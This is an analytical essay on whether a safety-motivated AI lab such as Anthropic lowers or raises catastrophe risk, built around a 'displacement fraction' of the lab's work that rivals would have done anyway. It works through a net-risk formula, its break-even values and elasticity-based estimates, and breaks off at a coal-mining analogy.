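# How the case for a safety-motivated AI lab depends on how much of its work rivals would have done anyway

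## The question and the displacement fraction

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Some founders and staff of these companies believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. A safety-motivated lab is one that such people start in the hope of making that outcome less likely. Critics point out that it builds the technology it warns about. Defenders answer that others would build it anyway, and less carefully. To settle this, either side would need to estimate how much of the lab's work its rivals would have done if it had never existed, and nobody can observe that directly.

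Anthropic is the main real example of a safety-motivated AI lab. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several of them had already done a good deal to advance the technology that worried them. At OpenAI in 2019, they worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves predictably as it grows and trains on more data. They then led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model.

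### Why people who fear AI would build it

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of its reasons, Anthropic argues that AI may have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, because more computation keeps producing more capable systems. The company warns that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition could push companies or nations to deploy systems that nobody should trust. A catastrophe could follow because the systems pursue dangerous goals, or simply because they make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high.

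The case for a frontier lab also depends on the claim that safety research needs frontier models, since someone could accept all of that and still choose to work on small models at a university. Anthropic gave several reasons for this claim. The most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level. Some safety methods only work on large models, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback guided by written principles. Researchers who care about future models also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models. Safety research would therefore need an institution that can afford to train such models and still puts safety first.

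Anthropic conceded in the same essay that if safety research requires large models, the people doing it may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The company described its strategy as balancing that danger against the danger of studying only systems far behind the frontier.

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave reasons beyond research for having a lab that is moderately competitive and much more concerned about safety than its peers. Such a lab could earn money to spend on safety work. It could try out governance and security practices that other companies would then copy, since copying a working practice is much easier than inventing one. It could give safety-minded people experience and credibility to take into government or other companies. With a lead of several months, it could set its AI systems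 to work on safety research before rivals caught up. Karnofsky also called this the trickiest item on his list, with the highest downside, because a lab can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders have no sure way to tell whether its leaders will. He disclosed a personal stake, as his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. He has since joined the company himself.

A single training run can both add and remove risk, in ways that can't be separated. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The run gave safety researchers a capable system to study. It also created another capable system that someone might steal, that might misbehave, and that competitors would have to respond to once it was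 on sale.

The case for founding the lab depends heavily on how other labs act when it exists and how they would act if it didn't. A later company text, which the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted with some scorn, describes Anthropic's position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". An essay in TIME describes the general worry that a safer lab which pauses may leave the future to a more reckless one, then questions the arms-race analogy behind it. In his notes on Anthropic's 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak fairly complained that it didn't discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would take any notice of its safety work.

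### Comparing two worlds

A net-risk verdict is a judgment on whether a lab's existence raises or lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, compared with a world without the lab, which would still contain other AI labs and a fair amount of danger. A dangerous lab can lower that probability if what would have taken its place is worse. Adding one more lab can also raise the probability, even if that lab is conscientious in everything it does.

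People often confuse this question with similar ones. Asking whether Anthropic could have behaved better means comparing the real company with an improved version of it, and a yes is compatible with either answer to the original question. Whether it should stop today is also a different question, because its rivals have had years to learn from it and would keep what they learned. An engineer who wonders whether to take a job there is asking about the effect of one additional employee, which may have almost no bearing on whether the company should exist.

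The forum user vals tutor objected to the choice of comparison in a short LessWrong post addressed to critics who share the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI. vals tutor grants that Anthropic has accelerated AI and still does, but writes, "I don't think 'nothing' is the counterfactual of Anthropic not existing." vals tutor thinks the more likely alternative is a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier. The comparison then has to cover whether that world would have had as much cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute, as much testing of models for dangerous behaviour, or as much prospective funding for safety work. The post's verdict is "Uncertain".

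The claim that "the lab accelerated AI" can mean two things. It can mean that the lab did work that advanced the technology, which is plainly true of any frontier lab, whether or not somebody else would have done the same work in the same month. It can also mean that AI is further along today than it would have been without the lab, which is much harder to establish. Even this second claim leaves out any risk the lab may have removed through its research and its influence on others, which has to be weighed against the acceleration.

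Defenders' standard reply, that others would have done the work anyway, has its own problems. Karnofsky used a modest version of it. He accepted that a world in which many people help AI labs looks worse than one in which few do, but he thought the second world was unattainable because most people pushing AI forward do not believe in the danger and will not slow down out of respect for those who do. He therefore found "I can't slow down AI that much by staying out of this" a plausible argument that people should weigh on its merits.

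A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post argued that claims that others would have done the bad thing anyway deserve some scepticism, because such reasoning "tends to assume too much certainty over the counterfactual". Part of the problem, the reader argued, is that second-order effects are hard to calculate in advance, even if people can sometimes see them afterwards. For example, one more serious competitor shows that competition is possible, which makes further investors more likely to put money in. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of this effect but thought it was small in a field with lots of players. The reader replied that the field near the frontier did not have lots of players in 2023.

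The stock reply also has more obvious gaps: it leaves out how much of the work others would have done, by when, and who they are. If a careless company would have trained the same model, then without the lab that company would control the same technology, which might be much worse or hardly different. A reckless lab could also give the same reply, because nothing in it is specific to safety-motivated labs.

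The two forum statements are compatible. vals tutor faults critics who imagine that nobody would take Anthropic's place if it didn't exist, while the reader of Karnofsky's post faults defenders who imagine that an identical lab would. Many outcomes are possible between these extremes, and it helps to have a number that shows where a given outcome falls.

### The displacement fraction

The displacement fraction, written *d*, is the share of the lab's frontier work that others would have done if the lab had not existed.

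Suppose a town's only mill grinds 100 sacks of flour a week, the town can't bring in more, and its bakers already use all of it. A new bakery opens and secures 20 sacks, leaving 80 for the older bakers. The town has as much bread as before. If the new bakery had not opened, the others would have baked all the bread it now bakes, so the displacement fraction is 1. This is the fixed-slot case, in which the lab takes a place that a rival would otherwise fill completely.

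In the next town, flour and demand for bread are both unlimited. The older bakers use 100 sacks of flour a week. A new bakery opens and uses 20, and the older bakers still use 100, so the town now uses 120. Nobody else would have baked the new bakery's bread, so the fraction is 0. This is the additive case, in which all of the lab's activity comes on top of what rivals do.

Most real towns would fall somewhere in between. If the older bakers lost a few customers to the newcomer and cut back by 5 sacks, they would have baked 5 of the newcomer's 20 sacks had it never opened, and the fraction would be a quarter. For AI labs, the flour stands for whatever limits frontier development, such as chips, skilled researchers, investors' money or paying customers. The fraction depends largely on how scarce each of these is.

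The bakery example also shows that the displacement fraction alone can't determine whether the newcomer does good or harm. In the first town, the amount of bread stays the same, but the bread may be safer or less safe to eat, depending on whether the newcomer keeps a cleaner kitchen than the bakers whose flour it took. A displacement fraction of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the newcomer does no harm. In the second town, all of the newcomer's bread is extra, but the town might still gain if the newcomer taught the other bakers to wash their hands. The break-even value of the fraction depends on the sizes of these effects. The example also leaves out bakers who see the queue outside the new shop and order a second oven. Karnofsky's reader had this kind of second-order effect in mind, and it would push the fraction down, possibly below zero.

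Arguments about Anthropic often amount to guesses at this fraction, though the people making them seldom put it that way. Jacob Watts, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaned towards a low one. He argued that AI firms are all losing money at present, so pushing one of them out is probably not easy, and that Anthropic may "basically be growing the space more than displacing nefarious actors". It could be doing so, he wrote, by drawing in investment, creating demand for products that run on language models, enlarging the pool of people who work on capabilities, and spreading MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The "calculated bet" implies a fraction nearer the high end. On that reasoning, powerful AI is coming regardless, and the lab mostly takes a place at the frontier that somebody else would have held.

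### What the fraction counts

The activity in question is frontier training and release, which means making models at or near the most capable level of the day and giving other people access to them. A lab can train a model without releasing it straight away, as happened with the first Claude, and rivals' likely behaviour may differ between the two steps. A competitor might have trained an equally strong model at about the same time but waited another six months to release it.

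The founding argument depends a good deal on what a lab releases. Karnofsky thought that a careful lab could have little effect on the speed of AI if it never released anything more advanced than what other labs had already released, and that it could still make large profits. A lab that breaks this rule has to rely much more on the claim that somebody else was about to release something similar. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would follow such a policy, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that the company itself described as advancing the frontier. If that complaint is right, an estimate of the displacement fraction from the company's early years is a poor guide to the fraction in later years.

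Some research is hard to classify as either frontier activity or safety work. Anthropic sorted its own research into capabilities, which makes models better at any sort of task; "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. Capabilities research counts as frontier activity because it feeds directly into frontier training, while alignment science mostly does not. Alignment capabilities research is harder to place. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This method makes models better behaved but also much easier to sell, and people in AI safety have long argued over whether it was safety research. Anthropic believes that it was. In comparing the two worlds, the label matters less than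 the effects, so any speeding up of frontier models counts as part of the frontier activity and any improvement in their safety counts as a benefit.

Those benefits raise the same counterfactual problem, because rivals might have done some of the lab's safety research too. Safety work therefore needs its own fraction, the safety replacement fraction, and there is no reason to expect it to match the displacement fraction. In the comments on a forum post called *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant doubted that the AI safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because companies have a market incentive to do that work themselves. Whether or not that doubt is justified, defenders of a safety-motivated lab make the same argument about its models. A defender who says that rivals would have trained those models anyway,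 but credits the lab with every safety paper it published, needs a reason for treating the two differently.

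## The net-risk formula and its break-even value

A frontier lab changes the probability of catastrophe in three ways. Its own models add risk. It displaces some work that rivals would have done, which removes the risk that work would have added. Its safety research, example and influence on policy reduce risk further. With estimates of each effect, readers can calculate how high the displacement fraction must be for the lab to do more good than harm. This calculation is a simple accounting model that follows from the definitions, not a published estimate of the effect of Anthropic or any other lab.

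### Adding up the terms

The own-activity risk, *L*, is the risk that the lab's frontier work adds, before subtracting the risk from any rival work it displaces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, distinguishes two sources of danger that both belong in *L*. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. "State hazard" comes from having a capable model in the world and builds up for as long as the model stays in use.

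Without the lab, rivals would do a share *d* of its frontier work. The rival-activity risk, *R*, is the risk rivals would add if they did all of that work, so doing a share *d* of it would add *d* × *R*. If *R* is 10 and rivals would do half of the work, they would add a risk of 5.

The safety benefit, *S*, is the amount of risk the lab removes through its research, example and policy influence. For now, *S* includes any part of this benefit that others would have produced without the lab.

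To compare the two worlds, write *B* for the risk from everything rivals do while the lab exists. Total risk with the lab is *B* + *L* − *S*. Total risk without it is *B* + *dR*, because rivals do everything they do now and some of the lab's work as well. Subtracting the risk without the lab from the risk with it gives the change in risk, *N*:

*N*(*d*) = *L* − *dR* − *S*

*N* is positive if the lab's existence makes a catastrophe more likely and negative if it makes one less likely. The background risk *B* cancels out, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is in general can use the same formula, though they will probably put different numbers into it.

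The middle term stands for the defenders' reply that others would have done the work anyway. Philosophers and careers advisers call this argument replaceability, and William MacAskill applied it to choosing a career in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013).

People also use the argument to excuse harmful work. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a page of course notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, mentions a job in a chemical weapons lab that someone else will take if you turn it down. In the formula, the simplest case in which the chemist makes no difference has three conditions: the replacement does all of the same work (*d* = 1), the work is just as dangerous in the replacement's hands (*R* = *L*), and the chemist does nothing useful on the side (*S* = 0). People who say "someone else would do it" are usually thinking only of the first condition,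 which often fails. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), an article from a careers-advice organisation, puts less weight on replaceability than the organisation once did, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when someone turns it down.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, makes a similar claim about whole companies. If one company pauses while the rest continue, it could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". Pausing a lab differs from never founding it, but the same calculation applies. The world is no safer only if rivals pick up enough of the paused work, and do it dangerously enough, to cancel out the pause's benefits. If the rivals are exactly as dangerous as the paused company, and that company was producing no safety benefit, they have to pick up all the paused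 work.

### The break-even fraction

The break-even fraction, *d\**, is the displacement fraction at which the lab's existence leaves total risk unchanged. To find it, set *N* to zero and solve for *d*:

0 = *L* − *d\*R* − *S*

*d\*R* = *L* − *S*

*d\** = (*L* − *S*) / *R*

The numerator is the harm the lab does, accounting for its safety work but not for displacement. The denominator is the most harm that displacement could offset.

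Government economists do the same calculation when they decide whether a road or a school is worth the money, and they call the result a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a guide for British civil servants, works one out for an imaginary project called Option Willow, which has benefits of £3,540,000 and running costs of £958,000. The project's net value falls to zero if the initial investment reaches £2,582,000. The planned investment is £2,000,000, so it could rise by £582,000 before the project stopped being worthwhile.

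The method is also useful when nobody can measure the quantity in question. For benefits that can't be expressed in money, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the main manual on appraisal, suggests working out how large the benefit would need to be for the project to break even, and then explaining whether a value of that size is likely. The same approach suits the displacement fraction. People can estimate *L*, *R* and *S*, work out the fraction that Anthropic needs, and then argue about whether the real one is likely to be that high.

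If *S* is at least as large as *L*, then *d\** is zero or less, and the lab lowers risk at every displacement fraction, except that it leaves risk unchanged when *S* equals *L* and *d* is 0. A defender who believes that Anthropic's *S* is at least as large as its *L* doesn't need to claim that others would have built its models anyway.

If *L* − *S* is greater than *R*, *d\** is above 1 and the lab raises risk at every fraction between 0 and 1. The lab is so much more dangerous than its rivals that its safety work can't offset the extra danger, even if rivals would have done all of its work anyway. A critic who believes this doesn't need to show that the lab enlarged the industry.

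In all other cases, the lab raises risk if the true displacement fraction is below *d\** and lowers risk if it is above.

### A worked example

In this invented example, one unit is a tenth of a percentage point of catastrophe probability. The lab's frontier work adds 0.8 percentage points of risk (*L* = 8), the same work would add 1 point if rivals did it (*R* = 10), and the lab's safety benefit removes 0.2 points (*S* = 2).

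If nobody else would have done any of the lab's work, *N*(0) = 8 − 0 − 2 = +6, so the lab makes a catastrophe 0.6 percentage points more likely. If rivals would have done all of it, *N*(1) = 8 − 10 − 2 = −4, so the lab makes a catastrophe 0.4 percentage points less likely. The break-even fraction is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, so the lab reduces the risk only if rivals would have done more than 60% of its frontier work anyway.

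The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their base values. All of its numbers are illustrations.

| Inputs | *N*(0) | *N*(1) | *d\** | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: *L* = 8, *R* = 10, *S* = 2 | +6 | −4 | 0.6 | Lowers risk if *d* is above 0.6 |
| More safety benefit: *S* = 5 | +3 | −7 | 0.3 | Lowers risk if *d* is above 0.3 |
| More dangerous lab: *L* = 10 | +8 | −2 | 0.8 | Lowers risk if *d* is above 0.8 |
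| Safer rivals: *R* = 5 | +6 | +1 | 1.2 | Raises risk at every *d* from 0 to 1 |
| Safety benefit above own risk: *S* = 9 | −1 | −11 | −0.1 | Lowers risk at every *d* from 0 to 1 |

With *L* = 10, the lab is exactly as dangerous as its rivals. It can still lower risk because of its safety benefit, but only if rivals would have done at least four-fifths of its work. With *R* = 5, the rivals are safer than the lab by 3 units, and the safety benefit offsets only 2 of them. The lab then raises risk even if rivals would have done all of its work. To break even, it would have to displace 1.2 units of rivals' work for every unit of its own.

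HM Treasury tests Option Willow in much the same way, raising the equipment costs by 20% and then 40% while holding every other forecast fixed. Changing one input at a time makes its effect easy to see, but it can mislead, because someone who is wrong about one input may well be wrong about the others.

### What moves the verdict

As *d* rises, *N* falls in a straight line with slope −*R*, so each extra 0.1 of displacement lowers *N* by 0.1*R*. In the base case that is one unit, or a tenth of a percentage point. The same 0.1 would lower *N* by two units if rivals were twice as dangerous (*R* = 20) and by half a unit if they were half as dangerous.

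The displacement fraction therefore matters most when rivals are most dangerous. Two people might agree about *L*, *R* and *S* but put the fraction at 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. In the base case, the first thinks the lab adds 2 units of risk and the second thinks it removes 2, a difference of 4 units. With *R* = 20, the difference would be 8 units. If the lab's rivals were harmless, the two would agree, because displacing a harmless company does not reduce risk.

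It also helps to know how far *d\** itself moves when one of the inputs changes slightly. Calculus gives the three rates:

∂*d\**/∂*L* = 1/*R*

∂*d\**/∂*S* = −1/*R*

∂*d\**/∂*R* = −(*L* − *S*)/*R*² = −*d\**/*R*

In the base case, one more unit of own-activity risk raises the break-even fraction by 0.1, so another tenth of the lab's work must replace work that rivals would have done. One more unit of safety benefit lowers the fraction by 0.1. Under the formula, a lab gets equal credit for making its own models safer and for helping to make everyone else's safer, if the two remove the same amount of risk. Both effects shrink as *R* grows, since a lab with very dangerous rivals needs to displace only a little more of their work to offset an extra unit of harm.

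The rate for *R* is −0.06 in the base case. More dangerous rivals make it easier for the lab to break even, because each bit of displacement removes more risk. This rate changes quickly, so it is a good guide only to small changes in *R*. At −0.06 per unit, cutting *R* from 10 to 5 would raise *d\** from 0.6 to 0.9, but the actual result is 1.2. Increasing *R* from 10 to 15 lowers *d\** only to 0.4. A defender who exaggerates how dangerous the lab's rivals are can therefore be making a bigger mistake than it looks, because the break-even fraction rises faster as *R* falls.

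In the base case, a 10% error in *L* moves *d\** by 0.08, compared with about 0.06 for *R* and only 0.02 for *S*. *S* still deserves attention because an estimate of it could easily be wrong by far more than 10%. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If *S* could be anywhere from 0 to 6, *d\** could range from 0.8 down to 0.2.

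### Why being safer than rivals may not be enough

Defenders of a safety-motivated lab often stress that it is more careful than its competitors, which in the formula means that *L* is less than *R*. How much this helps depends on displacement. It is easiest to see after splitting the lab's work into the part that rivals would have done and the part that they would not:

*N*(*d*) = *d*(*L* − *R*) + (1 − *d*)*L* − *S*

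This is the same formula with the terms in a different order. For work that rivals would have done anyway, the lab changes risk by *L* − *R*, which is negative if the lab is safer than they are. For work that nobody else would have done, it adds *L* in full, however reckless the rivals are.

When *d* = 1, the additional part is zero, so a lab that is safer than its rivals lowers risk even if its safety research achieves nothing. When *d* = 0, the part that rivals would have done is zero, and even a lab ten times as careful as its rivals adds risk unless its safety benefit outweighs its own-activity risk.

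For a lab with no safety benefit, the break-even fraction is *L*/*R*, the lab's danger as a share of its rivals' danger. A lab that is 80% as dangerous as its rivals breaks even if they would have done 80% of its work anyway, and one that is half as dangerous breaks even at 50%. Anthropic's argument that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others compares *L* with *R*. That comparison is enough to justify the lab only if others really would have taken its place, or if Anthropic is so much safer than they are that a small fraction is enough.

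### How the assumptions can fail

Using the formula means assuming that the separate effects on risk can be added together, that *d* does not depend on *L*, *R* or *S*, and that every unit of rivals' work is equally dangerous.

#### Adding up the effects

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can simply be added over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is then *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 but a probability of about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

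When two developers race, the chances of catastrophe that each would have alone don't add up to the total chance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower, using numbers from a scenario rather than from measurement. The leader alone, at full speed, has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the follower races too, the total is 80%, with 67 points from the leader and 13 from the follower. The leader's share falls only because the follower sometimes causes a catastrophe first; the leader is no safer than before. These shares add up to the total, whereas using each developer's standalone chance for *L* and *R* would count some catastrophes twice.

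This has a limited effect on the formula, because *L*, *R* and *S* can stand for amounts of hazard. The base case's *N*(0) of +6 would then mean an extra 0.006 of cumulative hazard. That adds about 0.54 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if the risk without the lab is 10%, but only about 0.15 if it is already 75%. Because more hazard always means more risk, the sign of *N* and the break-even fraction stay the same whatever the existing risk.

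Safety research is a bigger problem for the formula. The formula subtracts a fixed amount for it, whereas in Gan's model safety knowledge reduces the hazard proportionally. A year of safety research at the model's normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If this is right, the same research is worth more in a more dangerous world. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab's safety work removes 2% of all AI risk. If the total risk is 10 percentage points, that is worth 2 units, as in the base case. If the total is 30 points, it is worth 6, and the break-even fraction drops from 0.6 to 0.2. So although the background risk *B* cancelled out earlier, it still affects the break-even fraction through *S*.

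The value of safety research also depends on whether rivals use it and how fast everyone is developing AI. Gan ran the two-country model with and without the follower adopting half of the leader's safety progress. When both countries raced at full speed until they finished, the total risk was 99% without this sharing and 94% with it. When the leader held back its capability research and put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the total risk was 90% without sharing and 35% with it. These percentages are only as reliable as the scenario behind them, but they suggest that the value of *S* depends on what the other labs do.

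#### Keeping the displacement fraction separate

A lab's caution may affect how much of its rivals' work it displaces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If that happens, those competitors keep customers they would otherwise have lost and have less reason to cut back.

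Suppose the lab in the base case has a displacement fraction *d* of 0.7, so *N* = 8 − 7 − 2 = −1 and the lab slightly lowers risk. It then becomes more careful, which lowers *L* from 8 to 6, but it also wins fewer customers, and *d* falls to 0.3. Now *N* = 6 − 3 − 2 = +1, so the lab's existence slightly raises risk even though the lab itself has become safer. These numbers are invented, and a careful lab could also attract customers who value safety, which would raise *d*. Either way, it is a mistake to change *L* and assume that *d* stays the same.

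Gan's model contains a more extreme example, in which the leader must keep its monthly risk under a ceiling. The ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is left out, but raises the total chance from 80% to 97% if the follower is racing. The leader slows down late, when its AI models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up, using AI models that are just as powerful and less well understood. Gan's model is about countries, and labs in the same country may behave differently, but a developer that lowers its own risk can change how much risk comes from others.

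#### Rivals' risk per unit of work

The term *dR* implies that if rivals would have done half of the lab's work anyway, they would have added half of *R*. Economists' models differ on whether danger grows in proportion to the work like this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms. The hazard depends on how far the most advanced AI has moved beyond a safety threshold, and each further step adds no more danger than the one before. Gan assumes nearly the reverse, placing three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the progress towards AI that surpasses human scientists.

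The difference can change the break-even fraction substantially. If the danger of rivals' extra work grows with the square root of the amount they do, then in the base case they would add 60% of *R* by doing only 36% of the lab's work, and *d\** falls from 0.6 to 0.36. If danger instead grows with the square of the amount, because rivals would have done the easier work and left the most advanced training runs undone, *d\** rises to about 0.77. A defender's claim that rivals would have done "most" of what Anthropic does, if true, therefore puts the fraction above *d\** in the first case but may not in the second.

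Rivals may also become more or less careful because the lab exists. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race. In each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more but raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 players, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and being behind also seemed to make unsafe play more likely.

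The evidence about opponents' moves is stronger than the evidence about race position, because the effect of race position was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for players' first moves. The players were also risking their own winnings, and a company's managers might behave differently when the danger falls on everyone. Still, if a new lab pulls ahead and its rivals respond by cutting corners, the formula understates the net risk, because it includes the work that rivals stop doing but leaves out any extra danger in the work they continue.

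## What sets the size of the displacement fraction

A new lab needs researchers, money, chips and customers, which its rivals also want. The displacement fraction depends on how much the lab takes from them and how much it brings into the field from elsewhere. Supply and demand analysis gives a way to work out the split.

### Inputs that rivals also want

When a new lab starts hiring researchers, it pushes up their pay. The higher pay draws some people into frontier AI who would otherwise have worked in other fields. It also makes each researcher more expensive for rivals, so they employ fewer. The displacement fraction for researchers is the drop in the number rivals employ, divided by the number the new lab hires.

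Two elasticities determine that share. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage rise in the number of available researchers when pay goes up by 1%. The elasticity of rivals' demand is the percentage change in the number of researchers they employ when pay goes up by 1%. It is negative, so η denotes its absolute value.

Suppose that rivals employ all *Q* researchers before the lab opens. The lab then hires *q* people, and pay rises by a proportion *x*. The higher pay brings ε*xQ* newcomers into the field, and rivals cut their staff by η*xQ*. Together these have to account for everyone the lab hires:

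*q* = ε*xQ* + η*xQ*

Dividing the rivals' cut by this total gives the displacement fraction:

*d* = η / (ε + η)

Suppose the new lab hires 100 people in a field of 1,000 researchers. Rivals' demand elasticity is −1 (η = 1), and the supply elasticity is 0.25. Pay rises by 8%, which attracts 20 people from other fields and leads rivals to employ 80 fewer, so the displacement fraction is 0.8. If researchers were much easier to attract, with a supply elasticity of 4, pay would rise by only 2%. The lab would get 80 people from other fields and 20 from rivals, and the fraction would be 0.2.

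With a fixed supply of researchers, ε is 0 and the fraction is 1, as with the bakers who shared a limited amount of flour. As ε grows without limit, the fraction falls toward 0. Rivals' demand matters just as much. If rivals keep their teams at full size whatever it costs, η is close to 0. Pay then rises until enough outsiders have joined the field to fill every post, and the fraction is close to 0 even though researchers are scarce. A bidding war for AI researchers is therefore ambiguous evidence. It suggests that supply is tight, which raises the fraction, but also that higher pay doesn't deter rivals, which lowers it.

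The same formula applies to money and chips. Investors can move money into AI from almost any other industry, so its supply may be elastic and its displacement fraction low. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips responds slowly and the displacement fraction for chips is probably higher, at least for the first few years.

The formula is an approximation that suits a small newcomer. A large lab's rivals make up less of the market, so their demand affects the fraction less. If the lab in the first example already employed 30% of all researchers, η would be multiplied by 0.7, and the fraction would be 0.7 / (0.25 + 0.7), or about 0.74 instead of 0.8.

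The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, and OpenAI would probably have struggled to replace them just by offering higher pay. If they would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and continued the same work, the fraction for that small group was close to 1, whatever it was for the engineers Anthropic hired later.

### Customers won from rivals

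A lab also competes for customers, and a matching formula covers them. When the lab starts selling access to its models, it pushes prices down. Buyers respond by using more AI, and rivals respond by selling less. If σ is the elasticity of rivals' supply and δ is the size of the buyers' demand elasticity, the share of the lab's sales that rivals would otherwise have made is

*d*(customers) = σ / (σ + δ)

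With σ = 4 and δ = 1, rivals would have made 80% of the lab's sales. With σ = 1 and δ = 4, they would have made 20%, and the other 80% would exist only because AI became cheaper. The formula assumes that the companies sell much the same thing. Where products differ, it is more useful to ask the lab's customers what they would buy if its models disappeared.

A rival that loses customers won't necessarily do less frontier research. Companies pay for large training runs before they have anything to sell, often with investors' money. Jacob Watts points out that AI firms are losing money, which suggests that current sales don't set their research budgets. Losing customers also frees the chips that served them, and the company can use some of those for training. It might even spend more on research to win the customers back.

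The displacement fraction for frontier work therefore depends on how much less rivals spend on that work for each dollar of sales they lose. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of AI a year and spends $6 billion on frontier work. Without it, rivals would have made $6 billion of those sales. If they had put 30 cents of each extra dollar into frontier work, they would have done $1.8 billion more of it, or 30% of what the lab does. The displacement fraction is then 0.3 for frontier work, compared with 0.6 for customers. If investors fund rivals' research regardless of sales, the fraction for frontier work is 0.

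### Combining the inputs

The lab's overall figure is an average across the inputs, weighted by each input's share of the risk from the lab's frontier work. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Displacement fraction | Weight in risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Capital | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Compute | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| All inputs | | 1.0 | 0.46 |

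The break-even fraction in the base case was 0.6, so at 0.46 the lab raises risk by 1.4 units. If the fraction for capital were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the total would be 0.66 and the lab would lower risk by 0.6 units. The lab starts to lower risk once the fraction for capital passes 0.48. Even if every researcher the lab hired meant one fewer at a rival, the total would reach only 0.52, so talent alone can't change the result. Two people could agree that AI companies compete for the same researchers and still disagree about whether the lab lowers risk, because one thinks its investors would have funded a rival and the other thinks they would have put their money into something else.

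Revenue from customers is one source of capital, so listing customers separately from capital would count that revenue's effect twice. The weights are hard to choose because money pays for both researchers and chips.

A weighted average also assumes that rivals can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Suppose instead that they need all three inputs in fixed proportions and have none to spare. If the lab had never existed, they would have had 80% of its researchers but only 20% of its money, so they could have done at most 20% of its work. If rivals already have all the researchers and money they can use and lack only chips, the fraction for compute, 0.6, applies to the whole lab. The same three estimates can give an overall fraction of 0.2, 0.46 or 0.6, depending on what limits rivals.

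### Evidence on talent and capital

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, offers some evidence that AI companies recruit from the same pool. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

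People who turned down a rival to join Anthropic would presumably have worked for that rival otherwise. But the rival may have hired someone else instead, so the displacement fraction *d* isn't necessarily 1 even for them. Others may have joined Anthropic because they would not work at any less careful lab, and hiring them took no one away from a rival. Amodei tells the story to show that Anthropic improves its rivals' behaviour, which would add to the safety benefit *S*. But the more his recruits cared about safety, the less certain it is that they would have done frontier work elsewhere, so the same story can support both a larger *S* and a smaller *d*.

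For capital, the displacement fraction depends on what Anthropic's investors would otherwise have done with their money and on how much of it Anthropic spends on frontier work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale in history. That total is consistent both with a critic's claim that the company draws huge sums into AI and with a defender's reply that the same investors would have bought shares in another AI company. Even from a good estimate for 2026, we would learn little about the investors who funded the company in 2021, when far fewer people wanted to own part of an AI lab.

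### Perfect substitution in coal

Arguments about fossil fuels depend on the same claim. If a government refuses to let a company mine coal, other mines may sell more, so the refusal may cut emissions by less than the blocked coal would have produced. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, US agencies repeatedly argued for "perfect substitution", the theory that other mines would replace all of the coal, which amounts to a displacement fraction of 1.

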